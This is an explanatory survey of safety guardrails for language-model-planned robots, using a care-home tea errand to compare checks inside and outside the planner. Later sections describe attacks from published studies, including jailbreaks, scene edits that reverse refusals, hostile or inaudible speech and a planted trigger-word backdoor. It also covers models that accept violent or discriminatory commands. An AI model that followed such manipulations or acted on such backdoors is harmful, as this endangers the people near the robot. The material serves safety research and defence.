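# Safety Rules and Ethical Guardrails for Robots Planned by Language Models, Inside and Outside the Model

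## How a language model plans for a robot, and where rules can be enforced

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Since about 2022, roboticists have used such models to turn requests in ordinary language into robot actions. The model breaks a request into steps, and conventional robot software carries them out. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts PaLM-SayCan and Code as Policies, both from 2022, among the early systems. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced a Google model of this kind that outside developers can use.

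An older industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer fixed in advance, so the engineer could fix its safety rules at the same time. Engineers can't do this for a robot that takes open-ended requests, because they don't know everything it will be asked to do. Such a robot needs guardrails, meaning any mechanisms that stop it from doing something unsafe or forbidden. A guardrail can be in the language model or at several points between the model and the motors, and its position determines what information it can use and what can defeat it.

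Suppose a resident of a care home asks a one-armed robot on wheels for tea. The language model can call four ready-made actions, or skills, by name: goto, pick, wait_until_cool and handover. Under the home's three rules, the robot must not hand a hot drink to a resident, must not enter an occupied bathroom, and must stay at least 0.5 m from people while it drives. The robot is imaginary, but its hardware is fairly ordinary. *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (Fumoto, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-armed Toyota robot that takes spoken commands through an LLM, which a student team entered in RoboCup@Home, a contest for household robots. A real care home would have to choose its model carefully. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare.

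### From speech to movement

The resident in room 4 asks for a cup of tea, and a microphone turns the sound into a stream of numbers. Fumoto and colleagues use Whisper, a speech recognition model, to transcribe the recording, then give the text to the planner (the language model that turns an instruction into a sequence of robot actions). With the interface in Google's *Robotics with streaming*, the application sends raw audio straight to the planner at 16,000 samples a second. The choice matters for guardrails because a filter can examine a transcript before the planner receives it. With direct audio, the first text in the chain may be the planner's own output.

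Along with the request, Fumoto and colleagues give the planner a description of the robot's role, information about the surroundings and a list of 12 skills. *ADM-Planner* (2026), a system for wheeled robots with arms, adds the robot's position, the object it is holding, the outcome of the last skill and the standing rules of the task. Each skill has a signature, a line that gives its name and the kind of argument it accepts. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), the signature for goto shows that the skill takes the name of a destination and returns true if the robot got there.

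Information about the surroundings comes from the scene model, the robot's structured record of rooms, objects and people. Ravichandran and colleagues store theirs as a graph whose nodes are places and objects. Its links show which places connect and from which place the robot can reach an object. In the care home, the scene model might record that the tea is hot and in the kitchen, and that the bathroom on the corridor is occupied. Every later step relies on such entries. Fumoto and colleagues warn that a typing error in a hand-made map can cause unexpected behaviour, which is one reason they now scan the furniture with a phone.

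From all this the planner writes a plan, an ordered list of skill calls. In the notation of *ADM-Planner*, a plan is P = (a₁, …, a_H), where each step a_j = (ℓ_j, ϑ_j) pairs a skill name ℓ_j with its arguments ϑ_j. For the tea, H = 5:

```
goto(kitchen)
pick(tea)
wait_until_cool(tea)
goto(room_4)
handover(tea, resident)
```

Some planners do not commit to a full list of steps in advance. In Google's interface, the model issues one call, waits for the result and then picks the next. *ADM-Planner* writes a list but releases only the next step, then plans again from whatever state the robot has reached. Before each release, a small deterministic program checks that the skill exists, its arguments have the right type, the objects are real entries and the robot can carry them. Ethical rules could be enforced at the same point, although this program tests whether a step makes sense and was not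 designed to hold such rules.

Google's model controls the robot's motors only indirectly. It sends a message containing a function name and arguments to the developer's application, which runs the matching function on the robot and reports back. The application's code is the easiest place in the chain to add a check outside the model.

The skill then runs. For goto(room_4), it looks up the room's coordinates in the scene model, and a motion planner computes a path there. A motion controller turns the path into wheel speeds and joint movements and sends them to the motors, correcting them many times a second from sensor readings. *MomaGraph* (2025) describes a two-armed robot with a similar design, in which a library of basic skills converts each step of the plan into a trajectory. *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a system that also leaves execution to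 a conventional motion planner and controller, although its language model and motion planner read the same scene record.

Information is lost between the planner and the controller. The planner has the words "tea" and "resident" but not the arm's detailed position at each instant. The controller has precise positions and speeds, but those numbers don't show that the load is tea, let alone hot tea.

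### Named skills and direct movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movement commands directly, instead of a list of skill calls. RT-2, an influential VLA from 2023, encodes movements as tokens, the same kind of units a language model uses to write text. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents Google's current model, which can control an entire humanoid, including its fingers.

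Rules are much easier to enforce on a written plan than on the output of a VLA. If wait_until_cool(tea) were missing from the plan above, the error would be visible in the text, and a short program could catch it before the robot moves by searching for the handover of a hot drink with no wait before it. A VLA on the same errand produces a long series of motor commands, none of which stands for "hand over" or "tea". Kim and colleagues work through such a case and conclude that a check on decisions has no plan to screen, so protection must come mainly from limits on motion. They add that commands that each look reasonable can still add up to an unsafe path.

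Many robots combine the two designs. In *MoMaStage* (2026), a named skill may run on a VLA, another learned policy or a rule-based controller. Hansen and Xu describe the same arrangement, with developers declaring a VLA as one of the tools the planner can call. The call is still readable, but the movement the VLA produces is not, so a check can approve pick(tea) without any information about how the arm will move.

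Some readable plans are also easier for a program to check than others. The argument in goto(kitchen) comes from a short list of places, so a program can match it against a rule symbol by symbol. In one of Google's code examples, the planner instead calls a function named run_instruction and passes it the next step, apparently as free text. A person can read that too, but a program will probably need a second language model to interpret an arbitrary sentence.

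### Action, decision and human-centred safety

The three care-home rules are different in kind, and Kim and colleagues supply useful names for the differences.

*Action safety* concerns physical movement, such as collisions, joint limits and contact force, and it includes the 0.5 m rule. Control engineers have good methods for such rules because distance and force can be measured, but these methods must run fast. Google's interface passes the planner at most one image per second. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers at least a metre between images, twice the 0.5 m margin, so only a faster component can enforce the rule.

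*Decision safety* concerns whether an act is appropriate given what the objects are and what is happening around them. Kim and colleagues borrow the example of a soft toy on a hot stove. Handing scalding tea to a resident is the same type of mistake, since the arm may move slowly and touch nobody but still cause a burn. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that current models make such mistakes on real hardware. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5, controlling a robot arm, dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and a collision-free path would not have prevented this. Across six leading models, between 9% and 77% of runs ended in actual or potential harm when the team's safeguard was off. The team built its tasks around hazards, so these figures do not estimate how often everyday errands go wrong.

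In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots that use learned models, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an instruction with no harmful language in it can lead to a hazardous action. A filter that looks for suspicious words would correctly pass an innocent request such as "bring me a cup of tea" every time.

*Human-centred safety*, the hardest of the three to define, concerns whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over a longer period. A robot could stay 0.5 m away, cool every cup and still frighten a resident who is hard of hearing by rolling up silently from behind. No fixed number can define this kind of safety, because different things alarm different people, and what alarms them changes as they get used to the robot.

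The bathroom rule fits both of the last two categories. It concerns decision safety because the call goto(bathroom) is fine when the room is empty and forbidden when somebody is in it. But the harm is to privacy and dignity, and a robot could cause it while staying within every physical limit.

### What "outside the model" means

Plenty of safety features look external and turn out to depend on the planner. A guardrail is outside the model, in the strict sense, if it meets three conditions:

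- it runs separately from the planner;
- every action must pass through it before anything moves;
- nothing the planner writes can switch it off.

An external guardrail is one that meets these conditions and can block or change what the planner proposes. Kim and colleagues similarly call for a "non-bypassable" layer between the models and the robot's physical execution. They also say the guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it guards, and should share as little training data as possible, so that the two do not make the same errors.

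A sentence in the planner's prompt that forbids hot drinks may well help, but it does not meet the separation condition, because the same model reads the sentence and writes the plan.

If every action must pass a check, the movements within a skill must be checked too. If a check inspects only goto calls, but the handover skill drives the last metre to the resident, the robot moves near a person unchecked. Long skills raise the same problem, so Zhu and colleagues add a check partway through, just before the gripper opens or the robot pours. Their planner has "no standing permission to act on the robot". Each approval covers one task, one action or one such operation and then lapses. In the architecture that Feng and colleagues describe, the decision software sends messages to the hardware through middleware, a shared communication layer. If the planner's program can send motor messages directly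 on that layer, it can bypass a check placed elsewhere.

A guardrail can depend on the planner in an obvious way, as when its rules are in a file that the planner has permission to edit. Google's own safety features depend on the planner more subtly. Parada reports that the planning model can detect people nearby, trigger safety functions and stop the robot. The stop may be well engineered, but in this arrangement it happens only when the planner calls for it. If the planner overlooks the resident in the corridor, the robot keeps driving. By the definition above, this guardrail is inside the model.

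The wording of an instruction may sway a second language model that reads it, even if that model runs on its own computer, examines every plan and holds a veto that the planner cannot remove. The task check of Zhu and colleagues reads the user's instruction together with the camera images, because it has to judge the request in its setting, so a manipulative instruction reaches the guardrail as well as the planner. Ravichandran and colleagues use a separate model that never receives the user's words. It reads the designer's rules and the scene model and writes formal constraints, and a conventional program then checks the plan against them.

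Shielding the second model this way removes the direct route for persuasion, but the model can still make ordinary errors. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that their checking program always returns a plan that satisfies the constraints, and they acknowledge that safety therefore depends on whether the constraints are right. When *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested the system, every harmful plan that got through resulted from a constraint the second model had written incorrectly.

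The protections closest to the motors do not depend on language. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software framework for robots, treats the robot's own joint limits, collision detection and emergency stop as the most authoritative layer of protection. These keep working when the software above them fails, but they have no information about the task the robot is doing. The table lists the main places where rules can be enforced. Kim and colleagues argue that none of them is sufficient by itself.

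| Place | What it receives | What it could do on the tea errand | Outside the planner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model, through training or a constitution (a written list of rules in ordinary language) | Instruction, skill list, scene model | Refuse, or include wait_until_cool in the plan | No |
| Check of the plan against formal rules | Skill calls, scene model | Block a handover with no wait before it, or a goto into an occupied bathroom | Yes, if the three conditions hold |
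| Judge model (a second model that decides whether an instruction, plan or action is safe) | Some mix of instruction, plan and camera images | Reject an act that no written rule mentions | Yes, under the same conditions, but wording may sway it |
| Motion controller with a safety filter (which changes a motion command as little as needed to keep the robot in a safe state) | Positions, speeds, distances | Slow down or steer away to keep 0.5 m from people | Yes, under the same conditions |
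| Hardware and safety-rated functions (protective functions built and tested to a stated reliability) | Signals from sensors and stop buttons | Stop the robot or limit its force | Yes, under the same conditions |

Separate guardrails can still share a source of error. If the scene model lists the occupied bathroom as empty, a formal check will approve the visit, and so will a judge model that relies on the same record. Feng and colleagues describe this problem in general terms: faults in perception affect the robot's movements without being caught by the checks on meaning. A distance sensor wired to the motion controller would still keep the robot half a metre from the person inside, but only after the robot had entered the room.

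## Safety inside the planning model: refusals and written constitutions

The care home's simplest protection against scalding tea is a planner that doesn't write a dangerous plan. This takes no extra software. Developers encourage this by training the model on harmful and harmless text, by writing rules in its prompt and, more recently, by training it on examples of physical danger.

### How a planner comes to refuse

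A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and choosing among the likely ones. After its first round of training, in which it only learns to continue text, it will often go along with a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with good replies, some of which are refusals. People or other models then compare alternative replies, and the developers train the model to produce the preferred kind more often. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, the model criticises and rewrites its own replies using written principles, and is then trained on the rewritten replies.

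Many robot planners are general-purpose models or closely related to them, so they come with the safety training given to chatbots. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and reports that the two follow its policies on harmful content about equally well. The research roadmap *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes an early evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, outperformed purpose-trained robot policies on many benchmarks without any training for the tasks.

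Rules in the prompt are the easiest to add. The text that the planner receives before any instruction can describe what the robot can do and then list what it must not do. The model doesn't change, so the care home could add its bathroom rule in a minute. The rule works by making some replies more likely than others.

Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Refusals That Bend*, measured that effect in a small open model, Qwen3-VL-30B. They asked it whether it should reject a task t, let it reason in writing, and then read off the probabilities of its two possible answers. Their compliance margin is

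c(t) = log p_no(t) − log p_yes(t)

where "yes" means "reject the task". A positive margin means the model leans towards carrying the task out. They then asked again without the constitution, which gave a second margin, c₀(t), and took the difference:

reliance(t) = c₀(t) − c(t)

A large difference means that the model refuses mainly because of the written rules. In an invented example, the margin for the hot tea is +1 without the rules and −2 with them, so the reliance is 3. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the chance of rejection rises from 27% to 88%. A rule in a prompt can therefore make compliance very unlikely, but not impossible, because any finite margin leaves some chance of a "yes".

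### Why refusals learned from text miss physical hazards

Instructions for building a bomb are dangerous wherever somebody reads them, so a chatbot can usually judge a request from its words, but a planner often can't, as the innocent request for tea showed. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, gives another example in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026): pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The action and the liquid are the same, so a model that has learned to refuse certain kinds of text has little basis for distinguishing the two cases.

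Some evidence suggests that models refuse based on the text alone when they can. Lin and colleagues cite VLSBench, a 2025 test for models that take both text and images, which showed that a model refuses without consulting the picture when the text already states the hazard. This does no harm when the text is explicit, but it means a model can score well on explicit requests without learning to connect an instruction to a scene.

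Lin and colleagues then tested how well refusals hold up when the scene changes. They took 1,121 tasks from an existing dataset, each pairing an instruction with a photorealistic image of a home or public place. The dataset's creators had labelled every instruction unsafe. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2 with a written constitution in its prompt, refused 846 of the tasks, about three-quarters. This count overstates outright refusals, because it includes plans that replaced the task with a safer one or dealt with the hazard first.

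For each refused task, the team made 20 ordinary changes to the scene, one at a time, without changing the instruction. At least one change reversed the refusal in 171 tasks (20.2%). In one case, the planner first refused to put luggage beside a fire exit and identified the risk. After a change unrelated to the exit, it planned to carry every bag there.

Models can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so the team also repeated each request with the original image. Only 0.24% of the refusals were reversed on this repeat, compared with an average of 5.68% after the scene was changed. Chance therefore explains little of the result. Changes picked without any knowledge of the task reversed refusals nearly as often as changes picked to suit it, which means ordinary tidying could have the same effect as a deliberate attack.

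Models refused most reliably when the instruction named a serious hazard or the image already showed one. They refused least reliably when a plausible instruction and an ordinary room were dangerous only in combination. In a care home, for example, "Leave the linen trolley at the end of the corridor" would be dangerous if the corridor ended at a fire door. Chatbot training covers this kind of hazard worst.

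Lin and colleagues tested only one planner, on edited photographs. Another model judged the plans, and no physical robot carried them out. They audited a sample of the edited images, and 92.6% met all of their conditions, for instance that the edit had not made the task safe. The other images could have caused a little error, but the pass rate was the same for reversed and unreversed refusals, so bad edits probably don't account for the finding.

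### Robot constitutions, hand-written and generated

Google DeepMind brought the idea of a constitution to robots in AutoRT, a system it presented in early 2024 for gathering robot training data. A vision-language model described what was in front of the robot, and a language model used the description to decide what the robot should try. Nobody was giving the robot orders, so the language model's proposals needed limits. OODA Loop, a technology news site, described the resulting "Robot Constitution" as a set of "safety-focused prompts" inspired by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The prompts included an instruction not to choose tasks involving humans or animals.

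That rule suits a robot that practises picking things up in an office. In a care home it would forbid nearly everything useful, since handing tea to a resident is a task involving a human. The home needs narrower rules, which are hard to write by hand because somebody has to foresee each hazard and exception.

In 2025 a Google DeepMind team published a method for generating safety rules for robots. It starts with images of real places and hospital reports of injuries. Generative models turn these into descriptions of situations that a robot should avoid, and a language model derives rules from those descriptions. A step the team calls auto-amending then revises the rules to add nuance, since a rule drawn from one accident tends to be too blunt.

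In the care home, the method might begin with a report of a scalded hand. A first rule could be "do not hand hot drinks to people". That rule would wrongly stop the robot from handing hot coffee to a nurse who has asked for it, so an amended rule might forbid handing a drink that could scald to anyone who may be unable to hold it safely. The amended rule fits more cases but is harder to apply, because the planner has to judge a person's grip. The Google DeepMind team compared constitutions of different lengths to examine this trade-off between general and specific rules.

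The same work introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of datasets that test whether a model's judgements about robot behaviour match people's. Its undesirable situations were generated from the same kinds of source, real scenes and injury reports. A model judges whether an action is desirable, and its alignment rate is the share of cases in which it agrees with the human preference. The highest rate was 84.3%, with a generated constitution. Models with human-written constitutions or none scored lower.

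A good set of written rules helps, but even in the best result the model disagrees with people in roughly one case in six. The comparison with human-written rules may also favor the generated rules, because the constitution and the test were developed from similar material. A care home's own rules, for example, would lack that advantage on this benchmark but might still suit the home better.

Lin and colleagues tried to use their reliance measure, taken from the small open model, to predict which of Gemini's refusals would be reversed. In comparisons between a refusal that was reversed and one that held, the measure scored the reversed one higher 68.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Refusals that rest on the written rules, rather than on the model's own training, thus seem somewhat easier to reverse. The relationship is modest, and the measure and the refusals come from different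 models, but it suggests that a constitution is weakest where the planner would not have refused without it.

They also checked whether the refusals that gave way were for tasks that the constitution barely addressed. They scored how close each task was in meaning to its nearest rule, with higher scores meaning closer. The average was 0.277 for a sample of tasks whose refusals held and 0.280 for those whose refusals gave way most often, which is no real difference. The measure is crude, but the result gives little reason to think that adding more rules on the same subjects would fix the problem.

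### Training on physical danger, and Google's own tests

If a model learns too little about physical harm from text, the natural remedy is to train it on examples of physical harm. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, present a training method and a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. They again started from accounts of real injuries and added operational limits like those a robot's manual might contain. From these they generated realistic images, and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. The videos matter because a robot has to notice danger in time to stop it. The benchmark tests whether a model perceives the risk, reasons correctly about it and triggers an intervention.

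To train the models, Jindal and colleagues put a particular robot's limits in the prompt and taught the models to reason about them explicitly before answering. A model trained this way learns to look up a limit and apply it, so it doesn't have to memorise that one arm can lift 3 kg and another 10 kg. Developers can also read the reasoning to see where it went wrong. The team reports the best results to date on tests of whether models satisfy such constraints.

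Gemini Robotics ER 2 followed in July 2026. Google published two safety scores for it in a chart. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), written for the website of a company that sells customer-support software, reproduces them. "Safety instruction following" measures whether the model keeps to physical constraints while reasoning about a task. "Human proximity" measures whether it detects people within one metre.

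| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

The bottom row is surprising. Google released ER 1.6 in April 2026 as a specialised robotics model, yet by Google's own measure it kept to safety constraints less than half the time. Two general-purpose models did about twice as well. So the fact that a model was made for robots is no evidence that it plans safely for them. The jump to 97.9% within four months suggests that training can quickly improve how well a model keeps to these constraints, though Google's announcement doesn't show which change was responsible.

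Google developed the winning model, designed the tests and reported all of these scores. The scores may still be accurate, and Google deserves some credit for publishing its older model's dismal result. But in an outside test by Lin and colleagues, ER 2 refused only about 75% of the tasks labelled unsafe, compared with its score of 97.9% on Google's constraints. Both figures can be right if the tests measure different abilities. Following a stated limit is easier than noticing an unmentioned hazard, which household robots will often need to do.

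The proximity score also needs care because it is a single percentage, which doesn't show how the 7% of errors divide between missed people and false detections. Missing a person could injure a resident, while a false detection would only delay the robot's task. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when somebody came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. Before this generation of models came out, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* described a similar feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

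Google introduced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with ER 2. It tests a planner that directs a VLA and other tools, rather than one that answers questions about pictures. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it covers monitoring the surroundings. These tests are much closer to what a planner does on the tea errand, where the danger may appear only after the robot has set off. Google released the benchmark publicly, but its launch posts give no scores for it and refer readers to a separate safety technical report.

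### Discriminatory, violent and unlawful instructions

The ASIMOV tests mostly concern injury. A robot can also wrong people by discriminating against them or by helping somebody commit a crime. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024) tested language models for both in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. The models included GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B, Gemini and Copilot, according to Promptfoo's *LLM robot bias and violence*, an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities.

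To test for discrimination, the researchers gave the models ordinary robot decisions, such as how close to stand to somebody, what facial expression to show, whom to rescue and how to help at home. They included personal details such as gender, nationality or religion. A model discriminates directly if its decision changes when only the person's identity changes. The models did this, for instance by labelling only some groups of people untrustworthy.

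To test safety, the researchers gave the models instructions involving violence, abuse or unlawful acts and recorded whether the models accepted them. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model tended to discriminate, fell short on critical safety checks, and accepted at least one instruction that could have seriously hurt somebody. One command that models accepted was to take away a person's mobility aid. A care-home resident without a wheelchair or walking frame may be unable to leave the room, yet "take the walking frame to the cupboard" contains no violent word for a text-trained model to catch.

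The study was published in a journal in October 2025 (Culverhouse, 2025, *LLM-driven robots risk enacting discrimination, violence and unlawful actions*), but the named models date from 2023 and early 2024. They are several generations old, so the results should be treated as history rather than as a description of current planners. Newer models may well do better on the violent commands. The improvement between ER 1.6 and ER 2 isn't evidence about discrimination, though, because neither of Google's two published measures covers it, and Lin and colleagues didn't test for it either. Judging current models fairly would require testing them on the same decisions with the same personal details.

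Refusals are also poorly suited to preventing discrimination. Suppose the care-home robot keeps 2 m away from one resident and 1 m away from another because of their nationalities. Nobody has made a harmful request, so there is nothing to refuse, and each plan looks harmless when read alone. The discrimination is visible only when somebody compares plans across residents. Hundt and colleagues call for routine and comprehensive risk assessment before language models run on robots, and the King's account of the study compares the certification the study proposes to that of aircraft and medicines.

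### How far to rely on a refusal

The main argument for safety inside the planner is that the planner can weigh things no rule-writer thought of. A formal rule about hot drinks covers only what the scene model marks as a hot drink, so it misses a hot-water bottle with a loose cap unless somebody anticipated that case. A language model has been trained on accounts of thousands of household accidents and can relate them to the scene it is given. The experiment by Lin and colleagues gives this argument some support. The planner refused most of a long and varied list of unsafe tasks, and a closely matching rule made no visible difference to whether those refusals held.

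A planner can also add a wait if the tea is too hot, or ask the user if a request is ambiguous, which is more useful than just blocking the action. If a check could only approve or reject the handover, a rejection would leave the resident without tea or an explanation. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* treats asking the user or looking again as a valid decision whenever the evidence is insufficient.

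A refusal is only the planner's most likely output for a particular input. If the input changes, the output may change too, even if the danger hasn't. In the Lin experiment, an irrelevant change to the room was enough. Jailbreaks change the instruction instead. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which researchers got a robot's language model to agree to deliver an explosive device despite the manufacturer's guardrails. Ravichandran's group also found a gap between direct and reworded requests when it tested an external guardrail. Once the planner has agreed to a request, a safety rule in its prompt can no longer stop the robot.

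High average scores are also less reassuring than they look. At 97.9%, a planner fails on about one safety instruction in 48. Real errands differ from Google's test, so this rate isn't a forecast for a care home, but a robot working all day could meet 48 safety-relevant situations fairly soon. The failures may also be spread unevenly across tasks. Among the tasks where Lin and colleagues managed to reverse a refusal, a fifth of the changes they tried worked on the median task. In a home that relied on one of those tasks, the robot would fail far more often than the average rate.

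Some of the weak spots are predictable. Lin and colleagues combined several measurements from the small open model to rank tasks by risk. Of the 50 tasks ranked most at risk, 58% had a reversible refusal, compared with 20% overall. An operator could use such a ranking to decide which instructions to test first, though even a perfect list of 50 would leave out more than half of the 171 weak tasks.

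None of these figures measures how often a planner refuses something it should have done. Every task in the Lin experiment was labelled unsafe, so a planner that refused everything would have got a perfect score on the first stage. Refusing everything would be a serious failure in a care home, where a resident who can't reach the kitchen depends on the robot to carry out harmless requests. A proper test of a constitution would need harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, preferably set in the same rooms and worded similarly.

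Another practical difficulty is that the operator usually doesn't control the model. Utomo reports that Google retired ER 1.5 in April 2026 and set ER 1.6 to shut down at the end of August. A care home that had tested its constitution on ER 1.6 would have had a month from the launch of ER 2 to test everything again. The replacement scored better in this case, but a new version may refuse different things even if the rules in the prompt stay the same.

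Robey and colleagues, in *Science Robotics* in April 2026, accept both sides of this argument. They want clearer constitutions in the prompts of robot models, safety checkpoints at several stages of the system, and training data that includes safety information. Hamed Hassani, one of the authors, says in the GRASP Lab article that "safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end." Several of the authors also built the external guardrail of Ravichandran and colleagues, so their support for checkpoints is no surprise. Their support for constitutions is more telling, because they have spent years getting language models to ignore their safety rules. Of the measures they recommend, only a checkpoint outside the planner could still stop the robot after the planner has agreed to a harmful request.

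## Spoken instructions and the planner's guardrails

A typed request normally comes from a device that somebody had to unlock, but a spoken request can come from anyone in earshot. In a care home, that includes residents, visitors and staff, and speech from a television can also reach the planner. A refusal is only the planner's most likely output, not a guaranteed one, so it matters who can give the planner input and how many times they can try.

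### What speech adds to typed text

The most obvious problem is transcription error. Engineers usually score a speech recogniser by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words the person said, S counts the words the recogniser got wrong, D counts those it left out and I counts those it invented. If the resident says "don't bring the tea yet" and the transcript reads "bring the tea yet", one word in five is missing and the rate is 20%. A transcript whose only error is "a tea" instead of "the tea" would score the same and do no harm, so the rate doesn't show how often an error reverses the meaning of a request. Invented words are a particular worry because a recogniser that generates text can turn noise or silence into a fluent sentence, and a planner that reads only the transcript can't detect that nobody said it.

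Robot teams tend to report a simpler figure, the share of commands recognised correctly. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes an arm that transcribes speech and then plans. Three people each spoke 30 commands to it. Mean accuracy was 97.9%, and mistakes occurred only in longer instructions with several steps. The puzzle-building arm in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) recognised 94% of its Korean commands, but it listens for only a few fixed phrases and accepts transcripts that differ from them by up to two characters. That tolerance is reasonable when the phrases sound nothing alike, but it would be a bad rule for open-ended English, where "hot" and "not" differ by one letter.

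In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) tested an arm attached to a wheelchair. It responded correctly to 55 of 60 spoken commands, all given by one of the researchers. With so few speakers, neither this test nor the three-person one can show whether a robot would understand a resident with a strong accent or one whose speech has changed after a stroke. A care home would need to test the robot with those residents first. A single accuracy score also doesn't separate invented words from misheard ones.

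Speech doesn't prove who is speaking. As Xiao and Cossovich point out, a microphone picks up caregivers as easily as the user. Their system sends audio to its cloud model only after somebody says a wake phrase. This keeps out most nearby conversation, but a visitor can quickly learn the phrase.

The speaker may not be a person in the room. OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026) reports that researchers made voice assistants on phones and smart speakers take unauthorised actions by hiding inaudible signals in podcasts, videos and music. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 showed a related weakness in a robot dog, the Unitree Go2, which used Google's ER 1.6 and ER 2 models. According to the Russian news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), speech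 near the robot became part of the model's context and could shift it towards more aggressive behaviour. The report shows that this can happen with a current planner but gives no success rate.

Overheard speech can also stop a robot that should keep working. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a home robot that receives a task, a picture of the room and a transcript from its microphone. They added short false warnings to the transcript. In the worst case, during conversations of several turns, 98.3% of attempts halted the robot. The warnings didn't have to persuade the model to break a rule, because its developers want it to stop when it hears a warning. Steinberg and Gal also tried prompts telling the model to be more sceptical of audio, but every prompt that reduced the false stops also weakened the response to real hazards. Because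 they put the warnings directly into the transcript, the experiment doesn't measure what a microphone would pick up in a noisy room.

In a long conversation, a speaker can gradually build up a misleading background, so that no single sentence looks like a harmful request. A filter that examines one sentence at a time will probably miss this. A household robot may keep hours of talk in its context. Google DeepMind gives ER 2 a context of up to 128,000 tokens, enough for tens of thousands of words. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that pressure over several turns made chatbots less safe in both speech and text. Clearing the context between errands would help, but the robot would then forget what the resident told it that morning.

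### Transcribing first or sending audio directly

A transcript of a spoken instruction lets a filter examine the request before the planner receives it. The transcript can also be shown on a screen for the speaker to correct, and logged in case of a later investigation. But it usually leaves out the speaker's tone, signs of the speaker's age, and the noises in the room.

Xiao and Cossovich send audio directly to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which avoids a separate transcription stage and its errors on short commands. The model returns a structured record that names the target, the destination and the action to run. The record also includes a transcript so that people can audit each decision. The transcript is useful, but it comes from the same model that interpreted the request. If the model mistook "not" for "hot", the transcript could repeat the mistake, and an auditor might not notice it. A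 separate recogniser running on the same recording would provide a better check.

Direct audio gives a model the speaker's voice as well as the words, which ought to make it safer in one respect, but leading models often answer as usual when a risk is only audible. Wang and colleagues tested them with harmlessly worded requests, such as a child asking how to replace a ceiling light bulb and a speaker with slurred speech asking how to start a car and drive away. The models could usually identify such cues when asked about them, and they responded appropriately when the cues appeared in writing.

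In the care home, then, a resident who suddenly sounds confused and asks for help out of bed may get the same plan as on any other day, even from a model that could have detected the change. A separate program could detect such cues and write them into the prompt, for instance "the speaker's speech is slurred". The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that this would help, though they tested conversation rather than robot plans, and the program would make errors of its own.

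### Three different events reported as "voice bypass"

Reports of robots "hacked by voice" mix up three events with different causes, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

In *BADROBOT*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used ordinary voice interaction to get robot systems run by language models, including a real arm, to perform harmful actions that the models should have refused. Those models are now old, but the Black Hat demonstration suggests that what a robot overhears can still influence a current model.

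Spoken commands can exploit flaws in a robot's software. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that Chinese developers at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, showed that attackers could take full control of robots through voice commands or wireless links. heise's *39C3* gives a fuller account of similar work that researchers from the security company Darknavy presented in Hamburg. By speaking to a Unitree humanoid, they got its voice agent to run system commands with full administrator rights.

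A spoken phrase can activate behaviour that someone planted in the language model. Researchers at Binghamton University tampered with a planner so that a trigger word in an ordinary request made the robot "cut" a model hand instead of an apple. Popular Science reported the work after the team presented it at the robotics conference IROS 2026.

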